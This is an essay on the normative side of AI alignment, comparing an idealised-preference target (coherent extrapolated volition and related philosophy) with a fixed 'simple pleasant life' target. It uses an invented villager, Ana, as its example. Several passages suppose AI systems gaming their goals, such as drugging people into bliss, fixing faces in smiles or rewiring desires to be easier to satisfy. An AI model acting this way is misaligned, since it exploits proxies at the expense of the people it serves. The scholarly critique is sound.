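# Idealised Human Preferences or a Simple Pleasant Life: What Should a Superintelligence Aim At?

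## What are the two targets?

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence, which is so far hypothetical, as an intellect that is much better than even the most gifted people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to judging wisely and dealing with others. His definition excludes chess computers, which are good at only one thing, and corporations, which can do things no single person can but are not integrated enough to count as one mind. Newer definitions are similar. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call to prohibit the development of such systems, uses the term for AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Many leading AI companies openly aim to build such AI in the coming decade.

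Whoever builds a superintelligence has to give it a goal. Bostrom thought that the first one might well have no rival, so it could bring about almost any outcome and stop anyone who tried to interfere. He wrote that our entire future may depend on the goal its makers choose. Some goals are obviously bad. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also worried about a "false utopia", a future that people would now call desirable but in which they have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

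An AI's *alignment target* is the goal or standard its makers intend it to act on. Under the *idealised-preference target*, the AI brings about what people would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly and had time to reflect. Under the *simple-life target*, it brings about a fixed condition that its makers can describe in advance, in which people are safe, healthy and contented, and have company. Both sound harmless, and for many people they would presumably call for much the same help.

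The two targets conflict for somebody like Ana, an invented person. Ana lives in a safe, healthy, close-knit community and has no plans to leave it. She rates her life 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If she had the relevant information and time to think it over, she would leave to do mathematics among strangers, and would then rate her life 7.

### The question at issue

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem of aligning AI into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values in an AI so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values to encode. The choice between Ana's two futures belongs to the normative part. If engineers had solved the technical part, and a superintelligence would faithfully pursue whatever goal they gave it, they would still need to decide which goal is best.

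Some people who take the technical part seriously find this question premature. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) compared arguing over the goal to "planning the Victory Party After The Revolution", and he thought people did too much of it because it was the easiest part to argue about. He still wrote about the goal at length. A project can fail at the last step as easily as at the first, and in his view most successful revolutions failed at the last step by wreaking havoc after they won.

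Gabriel raises a different concern, that the two parts may not be fully separable. Much of the work he discusses uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. He suspects that it will be easier to give such systems goals of the form "as much of this as possible" than goals of the form "enough of this for everyone", or respect for rights. If he is right, the simple-life target may be harder to install than it looks, because a safe life among friends is most naturally a matter of having enough. That is a reason to doubt that engineers could deliver the goal, but not a reason to think the goal is worse.

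Assuming that the AI pursues its target faithfully rules out an AI that rebels, cheats or drifts, but the target may still be badly described. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and he got exactly that. An objection of the form "the AI would do this, and we would hate it" therefore still counts against a target.

### Welfare, preference and autonomy

*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Money contributes to welfare only as a means to other things. Welfare is also different from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good whether or not it is good for the donor. Philosophers generally sort theories of welfare into three families, a division that the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) credits to Derek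 Parfit's 1984 work.

According to *hedonism*, welfare consists only in pleasant and unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured an experience by its duration and intensity. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of delightful but illusory experiences. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to enter it.

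A *preference* is a want that ranks one state of affairs above another. According to the *preference theory*, welfare consists in getting what one wants, or what one would want if informed. The informed version exists because of cases like the orphan monk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to stay because he doesn't know what life outside as a cook or a gardener would be like, although he might well be better off leaving.

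According to the *objective-list theory*, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics call this elitist. Some defenders reply with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them.

Ana's two ratings do not settle which life is better for her on any of these theories. They are ratings of life satisfaction, which psychologists often use to measure happiness. A hedonist would want to know how her days feel. On the informed preference theory, the move looks like a gain even though her rating drops by a point. Someone who holds an objective list theory has to weigh mathematical knowledge against old friends.

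*Autonomy* means governing one's life by one's own choices, made with real alternatives and without manipulation. Some philosophers put it on the objective list. It differs from getting what one would choose. If an AI moved Ana to a mathematics department while she slept, it might give her the life she would have picked, but she would have had no part in choosing it.

A theory of welfare is about what is good for Ana, and it doesn't by itself determine an alignment target, which is about what the AI does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can consistently hold a very élitist view of what is good for people and a strict rule against interfering with how they live. The idealised-preference target also doesn't presuppose the preference theory of welfare, because people want many things for reasons other than their own good. Ana might want to prove theorems while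 admitting that the work will be bad for her.

### Writing the goal down, or writing down how to find it

*Superintelligence 14*, a summary of part of Bostrom's later book on the subject, describes two ways to give a machine a goal of this kind. In *direct specification*, people work out what they value and code it into the AI. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are a famous fictional example. In *indirect normativity*, people specify a way of finding out what they value and leave the AI to carry it out.

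The simple-life target is a direct specification, in which the AI's makers decide that safety, health, contentment and company are what matter for everyone the AI will ever deal with. The idealised-preference target instead gives the AI a procedure, which is to take a person as she is, work out what she would want with better information and time to reflect, and act on the answer. Bostrom sketched an early form of this, in which people unsure how to evaluate an outcome ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have judged it after thinking for a very long time, with more memory and better intelligence. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) extends the idea from one person to humanity, with an AI that acts on what everyone's idealised wishes have in common.

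The usual argument for a procedure is that people are bad at writing the list. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) argues that most goals simple enough to state leave out much of what people care about. One of his examples is Hibbard's proposal that machines should aim at outward signs of human happiness. Soares compares the difficulty to recognising cats in videos, where a formal test is nearly impossible to write by hand but engineers can train a system that works well.

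The two targets differ partly in degree. An AI with the simple-life target would still have to learn from people what good company is, and somebody has to write the procedure for the idealised-preference target, including how much reflection it allows and what counts as better information. Calling a procedure "volition-extrapolation" doesn't make it a good one. Yudkowsky remarks that one could give that name to a process that imagines a man replaced by a potted plant and then decodes the waving of the leaves. Still, under the simple-life target, the people who wrote the list have settled what a good life is before Ana is born, whereas under the idealised-preference target the answer depends on facts about Ana.

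### A simple life is more than pleasure

Giving people a simple pleasant life is a very different goal for a powerful machine from maximising their pleasure, though the two are easy to confuse. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reports that neuroscientists increasingly think of pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. According to the paper, a machine told to maximise human pleasure could therefore use drugs or surgery to add the greatest possible gloss to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying immobile on the ground.

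Suppose Ana spends the next fifty years in that condition, on a drip and in bliss. If she could still answer the question, she might rate her life 10. The AI would have met the goal of giving her pleasure but badly failed the simple-life target, because she would have no company and would not be healthy by a doctor's standards. Contentment is only one of that target's conditions, and extra contentment does not make up for missing friends. Hedonists may answer that the drugged life is better for her than it sounds. Even if they are right, it is not the life people have in mind when they propose safety, health and friends as a goal.

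The idealised-preference target must also be distinguished from a cruder one, maximising the satisfaction of desires. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that the easiest way for a machine to satisfy desires might be to change them, for instance by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground. Idealisation is supposed to prevent this by starting from the person as she is now. Ana would presumably refuse the rewiring if she understood it, and her refusal is part of what the AI has to respect. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude by recommending ideal-preference theories as a promising approach.

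### What people would want, and what they say or buy

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. In this sense Fred wants box B, even though he has never asked for it.

Purchases and other choices are no better a guide than requests. Economists call the wants that a person's behaviour implies *revealed preferences*, and Gabriel lists several problems with using them as a goal for AI. Any pattern of choices fits many different sets of aims. Addicts choose what harms them. Some people would like to control what their neighbours do in private, or to see others fail. People also form *adaptive preferences*, wanting less because they have few options. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on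 how people who have lived with misfortune and little hope accept deprivation more easily than the fortunate would. Ana is not deprived, but she may have adapted in a milder way, and a full record of what she has said and bought would show that she wants to stay where she is.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists the ways idealisation is supposed to change a person: more knowledge, time to consider more arguments, a better understanding of herself, and more self-control. None of this guarantees that she will want something sensible. Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If that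 desire survives reflection, an AI that aims at idealised preferences would help her count the grass.

### What the AI would do about Ana

Ana already has the life that the simple-life target calls for, so an AI with that target protects her community from disease, violence and want, and otherwise leaves her alone. It has no reason to mention mathematics to her. If the degree of contentment matters, it has a reason not to, because the conversation would eventually leave her among strangers and one point less satisfied.

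Under the idealised-preference target, the AI helps Ana leave. The drop from 8 to 7 is not a separate reason against helping her, because an informed Ana knows about it and would leave anyway. It is less clear what should count as helping. Yudkowsky lists several things one might do for Fred: advise him to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his own mistake and learn from it. There are similar options for Ana, from lending her a book to moving a few mathematicians into the village, and under this target the choice among them also depends on what she would want on reflection.

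One reason to begin with the book is that, on the informed preference theory as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a person benefits only from getting what she actually desires. If Ana would want mathematics but does not want it yet, then on this theory giving her a mathematician's life does nothing for her welfare until she comes to want it.

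## What would it mean to follow what people would want after reflection?

An AI that helps Ana leave her village is acting on a prediction of what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. Someone has to decide what this imagined Ana learns and in what order, how clever she becomes, and what happens to her fears, and the prediction depends heavily on those choices. Coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known attempt to specify such a process for an AI. Philosophers had already spent decades on a similar idea as a theory of what is good for a person, and most of the serious objections come from them.

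### Whose wishes count, and what the AI changes

In the 2004 proposal, the AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive when its makers set it running. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, explains this choice. Young children and uncontacted tribes count because ignoring powerless people would be jerkish, and not being a jerk is one of the scheme's main aims. Animals and the dead don't count directly. If it is right to care about them, the living should reach that conclusion on reflection, and the AI would then act on it. If the makers included animals directly from the start and this turned out to be a mistake, it might be impossible to undo.

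"Everyone alive" is also supposed to be a choice that rival groups could agree on without much haggling. A reader disputes this in a comment under the article. One could argue just as well for weighting people by their present influence, or for counting everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also strip most researchers, investors and regulators of much of their current influence, which is unlikely to win their cooperation.

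The AI then looks for what we would wish, as Yudkowsky puts it, "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together.

The case of Fred and the diamond is an example of knowing more. If Ana knew more, she would know what mathematicians do all day, how good she could become, and how often she would miss her friends. Thinking faster includes thinking longer and better. In Yudkowsky's example, a man has an elaborate scheme for getting a banana with ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

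Changing a person's character is more delicate. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI models Fred with less hatred, predicts that he would be horrified by the plan, and concludes that Fred would not want to kill Steve after reflection.

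Growing up together is part of the idea because nobody develops opinions in isolation. The AI has to model how people would talk to and influence each other, so Ana's friends would reflect along with her.

People's preferences also shape the procedure. Before the AI works out what Fred wants, it has to determine which of his desires he would want it to take into account. If people would prefer a different procedure on reflection, the AI can replace the one it started with.

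Yudkowsky has three rough measures of how messy the result is. *Spread* is how hard it is for the AI to predict which way a person would go. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. It is short if she would readily agree, medium if she would first need long education and argument, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible. Ana's move to a mathematics department is somewhere between short and medium. Yudkowsky thinks that people who help their friends should keep to short distances, because humans are bad at working out what others would want after reflection and too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks his friends should accept his decision. He thinks an AI needs different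 precautions.

### What happens when people disagree

The word "coherent" refers to agreement among these imagined people. The AI gives strong and settled wishes more weight than weak or confused ones, so a clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a mild, muddled preference of 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. That is a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

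If people's wishes don't agree on something, the AI leaves it alone. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want a paperclip-making machine to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings to them. Yudkowsky accepts that people's wishes might not agree on anything, and he insists that the AI must not force an answer. It should instead fail visibly and safely, so that its makers can try one or two other reasonable definitions of "want". According to Arbital, however, if the AI reports that people have no common wish to go on living, its makers have probably chosen a silly definition.

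Yudkowsky thinks we can expect some agreement because many quarrels rest on factual errors, bad thinking, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also suggests that opposing hatreds, such as those between Israelis and Palestinians or between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, cancel out, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up because it extends to everyone. This only helps if enough people share that goodwill deep down, and Yudkowsky admits that a selfish majority could produce something terrible.

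Under these rules, Ana's career seems to be in the same category as a pizza topping, because humanity presumably has no common wish about whether she proves theorems. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want emergency first aid and a small set of background rules they could understand, and would not want an AI that optimised every detail of individual lives. An AI that followed those wishes might end ageing and leave Ana's plans to her. It would help her leave only if people agreed, on reflection, that it should help individuals get what they would individually want.

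Yudkowsky argues against starting with individuals because that choice could not be reversed. Humanity deciding together can choose to hand everything over to individuals, but separate individual wishes cannot rewrite the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He also worries that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult, and that an AI extrapolating it strictly on its own terms might turn the child into something its parents would grieve over.

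The idealised-preference target therefore has a collective form and an individual form. The AI that helps Ana pack follows the individual form, which is also the one philosophers have mostly argued about.

### How Yudkowsky's own view changed

Yudkowsky revised the proposal within two days of writing it. He realised that he had confused a nice place to live with a procedure for finding out what kind of place people want, and he decided that CEV was the procedure. The rules about how much agreement the AI needs were only guesses about what a nice place would be like. They could also do harm at the start, because a procedure that needs near-unanimity before it can change would preserve the programmers' first attempt. He left the mistake in the text and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

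Yudkowsky kept the idea of CEV but came to expect less of it. Arbital still presents it as the ideal goal for a superintelligence whose makers are confident that they can give it a very complicated goal, but no longer as a goal for the first advanced AI, which should instead do some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger. People can agree in advance to pursue CEV after that, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even with a long time to deliberate.

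Most of these doubts are about execution, and they matter less if we assume the AI will faithfully pursue its goal. But Arbital also concedes that terms like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. If they are, whoever defines them makes some of the moral choices the procedure was supposed to leave to everyone.

### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive a process he named *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, while nobody praises, scolds or rewards her. A horror of mathematics that came from one unkind teacher might well disappear.

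There is a difficulty with asking what a fully informed person would want for herself, because her needs differ from those of the person she started as. An Ana who already knew everything would have no use for a book about number theory. Peter Railton dealt with this by turning the informed self into an advisor. On his account, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want or pursue, if she looked at her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a shorter version, which for Ana comes out like this:

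*x* is good for Ana if and only if her fully informed self, contemplating Ana's situation, would want Ana to want *x*.

David Lewis proposed a less demanding standard in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He argued that to value something is to want to want it, and that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Ana can meet this standard without becoming omniscient, but she has to imagine both lives as fully as she can and notice which one she wants to want.

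Suppose an AI applies Railton's formula to Ana. With the relevant information and time to think, she would leave. That doesn't yet settle whether leaving is good for her, because the formula depends on what the informed Ana would want the actual Ana to want. Perhaps idealisation has made the informed Ana brilliant, so that she would love a life of mathematics, but she can see that the actual Ana would struggle for two years and come home discouraged. She would then want Ana to want to stay. Or she sees that Ana has the talent and would rather Ana had a 7 with mathematics than an 8 without it, in which case leaving is good for Ana. She might also want Ana to want only a summer course. An AI that considered only what the informed Ana would choose for herself could miss these differences.

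Shemmer objects that even this advice has limits, because the advisor can't want Ana to want something it would be irrational for her to want. Ana must therefore have some rational way to acquire the desire, which depends on what the advisor could reliably get across to her. For Ana the restriction is mild, because she could learn most of what she'd need to know from a book and a few visits. It would matter much more if the advice rested on ideas she could never follow.

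All three philosophers tie a person's good to her own motives. Loeb (1995) explains why this is attractive in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. If Ana's good had nothing to do with what motivates her, she could fairly ask why she should care about it. Idealisation is meant to keep this tie while allowing that she can be wrong about what is good for her.

### Can one mind compare many lives?

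Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, both argue that nobody could have information about all their options at once in the form needed to judge them well. Sobel calls the full-information approach unworkable. To compare lives properly, an idealised advisor has to know what each is like from the inside. But people value things as they do partly because of what they don't know. Sobel, as quoted by Murphy (1999), says that the limits idealisation removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

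Part of Ana's contentment may come from never having wondered about life elsewhere. The advisor would have to forget mathematics to feel that contentment as Ana does, but then she would have nothing to compare it with. She could live through each life in turn, forgetting it before the next began, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel considered something like this and doubted that a person who suddenly remembered so many lives would be fit to judge them.

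This seems to me a strong objection to the claim that full information defines what is good for a person, since there may be no such thing as the ranking a fully informed Ana would give. It is weaker against an AI that has to help one woman compare two lives. Emigrants compare their old and new lives all the time, and their comparisons are useful even though they are imperfect. But if the AI settles for a "better informed" Ana, someone must decide how much better informed she has to be, and her answer might change again with the next thing she learned.

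### Would the advice carry any authority?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines meeting his own fully informed self, who has a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, which is full of tiny machines that bounce patterns of light off one another and compute something humans have no concept for. He learns that it is "kind of like happiness", but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would be inclined to choose a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead, which his idealised self tells him would be a ridiculously serious mistake. By construction, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process of idealisation, but it is hard to see why that should persuade him now.

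Rosati makes the related point that the changes needed for a person to take in so much information may turn her into somebody whose opinion has no special claim on the original. Sobel adds that the idealised self might find ordinary life so diminished that she would want her actual self to die, much as some people would rather die than live with severe brain damage. A reader's comment on Arbital suggests avoiding this by giving the idealised self only the knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources, so that she would see the original as misinformed rather than hopeless.

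I think that is roughly right, and Yudkowsky has a similar safeguard: the stranger the imagined self becomes, the less weight her positive instructions carry, though her warnings still count for something. An Ana who has spent a year among mathematicians can advise today's Ana with about the authority of an older sister, and the AI doesn't need to imagine her with a vastly greater mind to find out whether she would like number theory. However, if there are important goods that only a much greater mind could recognise, an AI that idealises Ana only modestly will never pursue them for her.

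### Why improve the wants at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that wanting makes things good should idealise those wants. We trust people with working watches and good eyesight more than others to tell the time, because there is an independent fact about what time it is and they are better placed to get it right. If Ana's wants are what make things good for her, there is no independent fact for her to get right by becoming better informed, so it's unclear why the wants she would then have should take precedence over the ones she has now.

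*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives cases in which actual wants are plainly not enough. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would make her unhappy. A man who has never tasted pineapple might love it. A natural reply to Enoch starts from such cases. The woman wants the marriage as she pictures it, and information would correct the picture, but the desire would still be hers.

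This justifies telling Ana what mathematics is like, but not taking away Fred's hatred, since Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would involve and want it anyway. To justify removing the hatred, Yudkowsky relies on Fred's own wish to be a different sort of man. If Fred had no such wish, the AI would have no grounds for calming him down first and would have to conclude that he really wants Steve dead.

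Enoch's question also matters less to someone choosing a goal for an AI than to someone defining welfare. People can want an AI to consult their informed wishes simply because they would be annoyed to get box A when the diamond was in box B.

### The order of reflection

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If an altruist learns that it would convert him too, does his idealised self read it? Today he would call it brainwashing, but after reading it he would say it had shown him something true. Carlsmith sees no neutral way to decide. If the AI relies on the man's present views about how to reflect, it gives those views an authority that his other views lack, although he might be just as wrong about them. If it relies on his idealised views about how to reflect, the method is circular, because the AI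 must already have idealised him to know what those views are.

J. David Velleman raised a similar problem for Brandt in 1988. The same facts can be presented in words, pictures or statistics, and from many points of view, and each version may move a person differently. Telling the AI to present them "vividly" doesn't tell it which version to use. In the comments under Oleg Trott's *Alignment*, a forum post that proposes a one-person version of CEV, one contributor recalls a related worry that your mood when you hear an argument can affect which arguments you come to trust.

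Some evidence suggests that the order in which people consider cases affects even professional philosophers' judgements. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people at the cost of one life, and varied the order of the cases. The order affected the philosophers' judgements at least as much as those of the other academics. Neither expertise on the issue nor a compulsory pause, during which participants were encouraged to think about variants of the case, reduced the effect. Such effects might still fade after years of thought, which a pause in an online survey can't test, but the study counts against assuming that they will.

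The best answer to all this is spread, or how much the results of different courses of reflection vary. Suppose the AI works through a thousand courses of reflection for Ana. In some she reads the number theory book first, and in others she first spends the winter nursing a sick friend. If she ends up wanting to leave in 950 of them, the order hardly matters. If she does in only 500, there is no fact about what she would want on reflection, and the AI should leave the options open and let her decide. Two contributors under Trott's post defend CEV in a similar way. One accepts that human values depend on the path people take, but argues that people would love many possible worlds compared with this one, and that picking one of those at random would still be a very good outcome. The other suggests extrapolating only moderately far, while the direction is still stable, and treating CEV as a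 signpost.

I think this is a convincing defence of acting on the clear cases, but it makes the target less informative. When the paths diverge, the AI has no verdict to act on, and nobody knows how often that would happen.

### Does reflection bring people together?

Whether different people's views would converge after reflection is also uncertain, and it is crucial if a superintelligence is to aim at what people would collectively want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues at length that disagreement is likely to survive reflection. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and a preference theorist can both support curing a disease. If each had vastly more power, the hedonist's ideal life might come to look like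 undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which the preference theorist might consider worse than what we have now.

Some present moral agreement also comes from conformity. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church received a revelation that his followers should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could be similar now even if much more reflection would make them very different.

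The World Values Survey, which tracks attitudes across many countries, finds that societies generally shift towards secular and self-expressive values as they grow richer. This might look like moral progress towards shared values, but Forethought replies that it may be a single trend that depended on historical chance. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic. Superintelligent advisors would correct many errors of fact and logic, but they would work from intuitions and ideas of good reflection that differ from person to person. If there is no objective moral truth, it is hard to see what would make everyone's views converge. If there is one, people may recognise it but find it so alien that they still don't act on it.

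I'm less sure about the image of the walkers, because it assumes that reflection sends people in more or less random directions, whereas correcting a shared error moves everyone the same way. Forethought also sets a very high standard, asking whether people would agree closely enough to reach a future that is nearly as good as possible. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could fail to meet it, because they might disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. CEV as Yudkowsky describes it can work even if people agree only on basic emergency help.

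There is evidence that people's views can converge over short periods. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major political issues, and put the same questions to a control group. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), they report that Republicans and Democrats moved much closer on policy and came to dislike each other less. The participants had moderators and balanced briefing papers, so their discussions were closer to growing up together than most political argument is. But they were discussing policies, and shared facts can resolve much of the disagreement about those.

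Professional philosophers are a better test for fundamental values, and they have spent careers on the arguments rather than a weekend. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them in 2020 and found a nearly even split. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology, which centres on duties, and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. However, about 77% would stay out of Nozick's experience machine, and 13% would go in. People who disagree about the general theory can evidently agree about a particular life, which is the kind of agreement an AI that acts on idealised wishes would need.

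Few people would, after reflection, want disease, violence or hunger for themselves, so people's idealised wishes are most likely to agree on avoiding these. An AI that acted only where nearly everyone's idealised wishes agreed would probably begin by protecting Ana's village from them, as would an AI that aimed to give people a simple, pleasant life. But the first AI would also have to avoid closing off futures that people had not yet made up their minds about, including one in which Ana leaves.

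## What would a simple pleasant life contain, stated as a target?

Almost nobody wants disease, violence or hunger, but a superintelligence needs more instruction than that to give people a simple, pleasant life. Its makers have to decide what it should measure and how much is enough. Proposals from the past twenty-five years range from a machine that looks for smiles to one that loves humanity. They appeal partly because the AI doesn't have to work out what Ana would want after years of reflection. They keep that advantage only as long as the makers can describe the life in advance and someone could look at Ana and tell whether she has it. As the proposals get better, most of them make the life harder to describe and check in this way.

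### Happiness read from faces and voices

The most minimal version comes from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. His *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) argued against governing intelligent machines by laws like Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. He wanted machines to have emotions that guide what they learn, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

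Engineers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then connect it to a more powerful machine, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they weren't. The more powerful machine would also learn to predict and value people's future happiness. Hibbard suggested adding measures such as health and wealth. If it worked, the machine would detect when Ana was miserable and act to make her happier.

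Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a machine, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" (quoted in Hibbard 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). The machine would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. In a later version of the objection, the machine covers the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

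In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily see the difference. It would still have to decide whether the smiley face counts as a smile, and its training photos don't settle that. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic collection of labelled photos fits a huge number of these sortings. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network trained to pick out photos of camouflaged tanks. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead.

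Later developments have weakened some of this part of the argument, but not all of it. Yudkowsky cited the idea of training a neural network on won and lost games to play chess as an example of the same naivety. About a decade later, programs that combined neural networks with search became stronger than any human by playing against themselves and learning from who won. Neural networks have also become much better at learning fuzzy human categories, although researchers can still construct images that fool them.

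Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the machine learns exactly which expressions people would call smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it has advanced technology, it can fix people's faces in permanent smiles and manufacture copies. Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this, conceding in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that his original plan might cause an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness.

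A smile is a simple target because anyone can check for it. But it is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and a powerful machine can make people smile without making them happy.

### Lasting contentment

An obvious improvement is to measure how satisfied people are with their lives over many years. Hibbard's *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* describes a later version of his proposal, in which the AI would learn to recognise "long-term life satisfaction" and would value it in everyone. Ana's 8 is roughly this kind of measurement. A forced grin wouldn't raise it, and a drug that wore off in an hour wouldn't raise it for long.

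Hibbard also gave this version up, because the AI could do best by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. Perhaps Ana rates her life 8 rather than 10 because she is slightly restless. An AI that maximised her satisfaction could cure the restlessness and change nothing else in her life.

Hibbard's 2015 book proposes a fix in which the AI judges a possible future by the standards of people as they are now. It builds a model of today's Ana, takes the model on an interactive tour of that future, and asks it to rate the future from 0 to 1. The AI gains nothing by rewiring Ana, because the model of today's Ana does the rating. It also counts only people who exist at the time of the assessment, so it has no reason to create others who are easier to please. It scores a future as 0 for anyone who would be dead in it. He adds that the AI must keep relearning people's values, since nobody would want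 to live for ever under the prejudices of a past century.

The repair seems to work, but it turns the proposal into one based on informed preferences, because the AI now shows Ana two futures and asks what she thinks of them. She might well choose the one with the mathematics.

Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer* describes how this kind of conversation tends to go. Somebody proposes that the AI should just make people smile, then changes the target to pleasure, to happiness, to "true happiness", and finally to whatever the machine's makers mean, with each target a little less simple than the last.

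### A list of needs

The makers of a superintelligence can use several measures instead of looking for a perfect one. The simple-life target already includes safety, health, contentment and company. Some control over one's surroundings is a natural addition, because without it a prisoner with good doctors and pleasant cellmates might meet the target.

The most developed list of this kind is by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who sets out ten "central capabilities" in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) and elsewhere:

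- a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and being safe from assault
- the use of one's senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachments
- practical reason, or forming and examining one's own idea of a good life
- affiliation with other people
- living with concern for animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

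Nussbaum wrote her list for governments. She holds that a decent society owes every citizen at least a threshold level of all ten items, and that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. Her list covers what people are able to do rather than what they do. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. An AI that used her list would therefore make sure that Ana could have friends and see a doctor, but leave the choice to her. Measurement would be harder for this AI than for Hibbard's machine, because a camera can show that Ana didn't eat, but not whether she could have.

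Nussbaum's list also includes an adequate education, with basic training in mathematics and science, under senses, imagination and thought, and the ability to reflect critically on how one plans one's life, under practical reason. An AI that secured all ten capabilities for Ana would have to make sure she learned some mathematics and had a real opportunity to ask herself whether she wanted to stay, even if she were happy without either. Doing this is also part of what the idealised-preference target would require.

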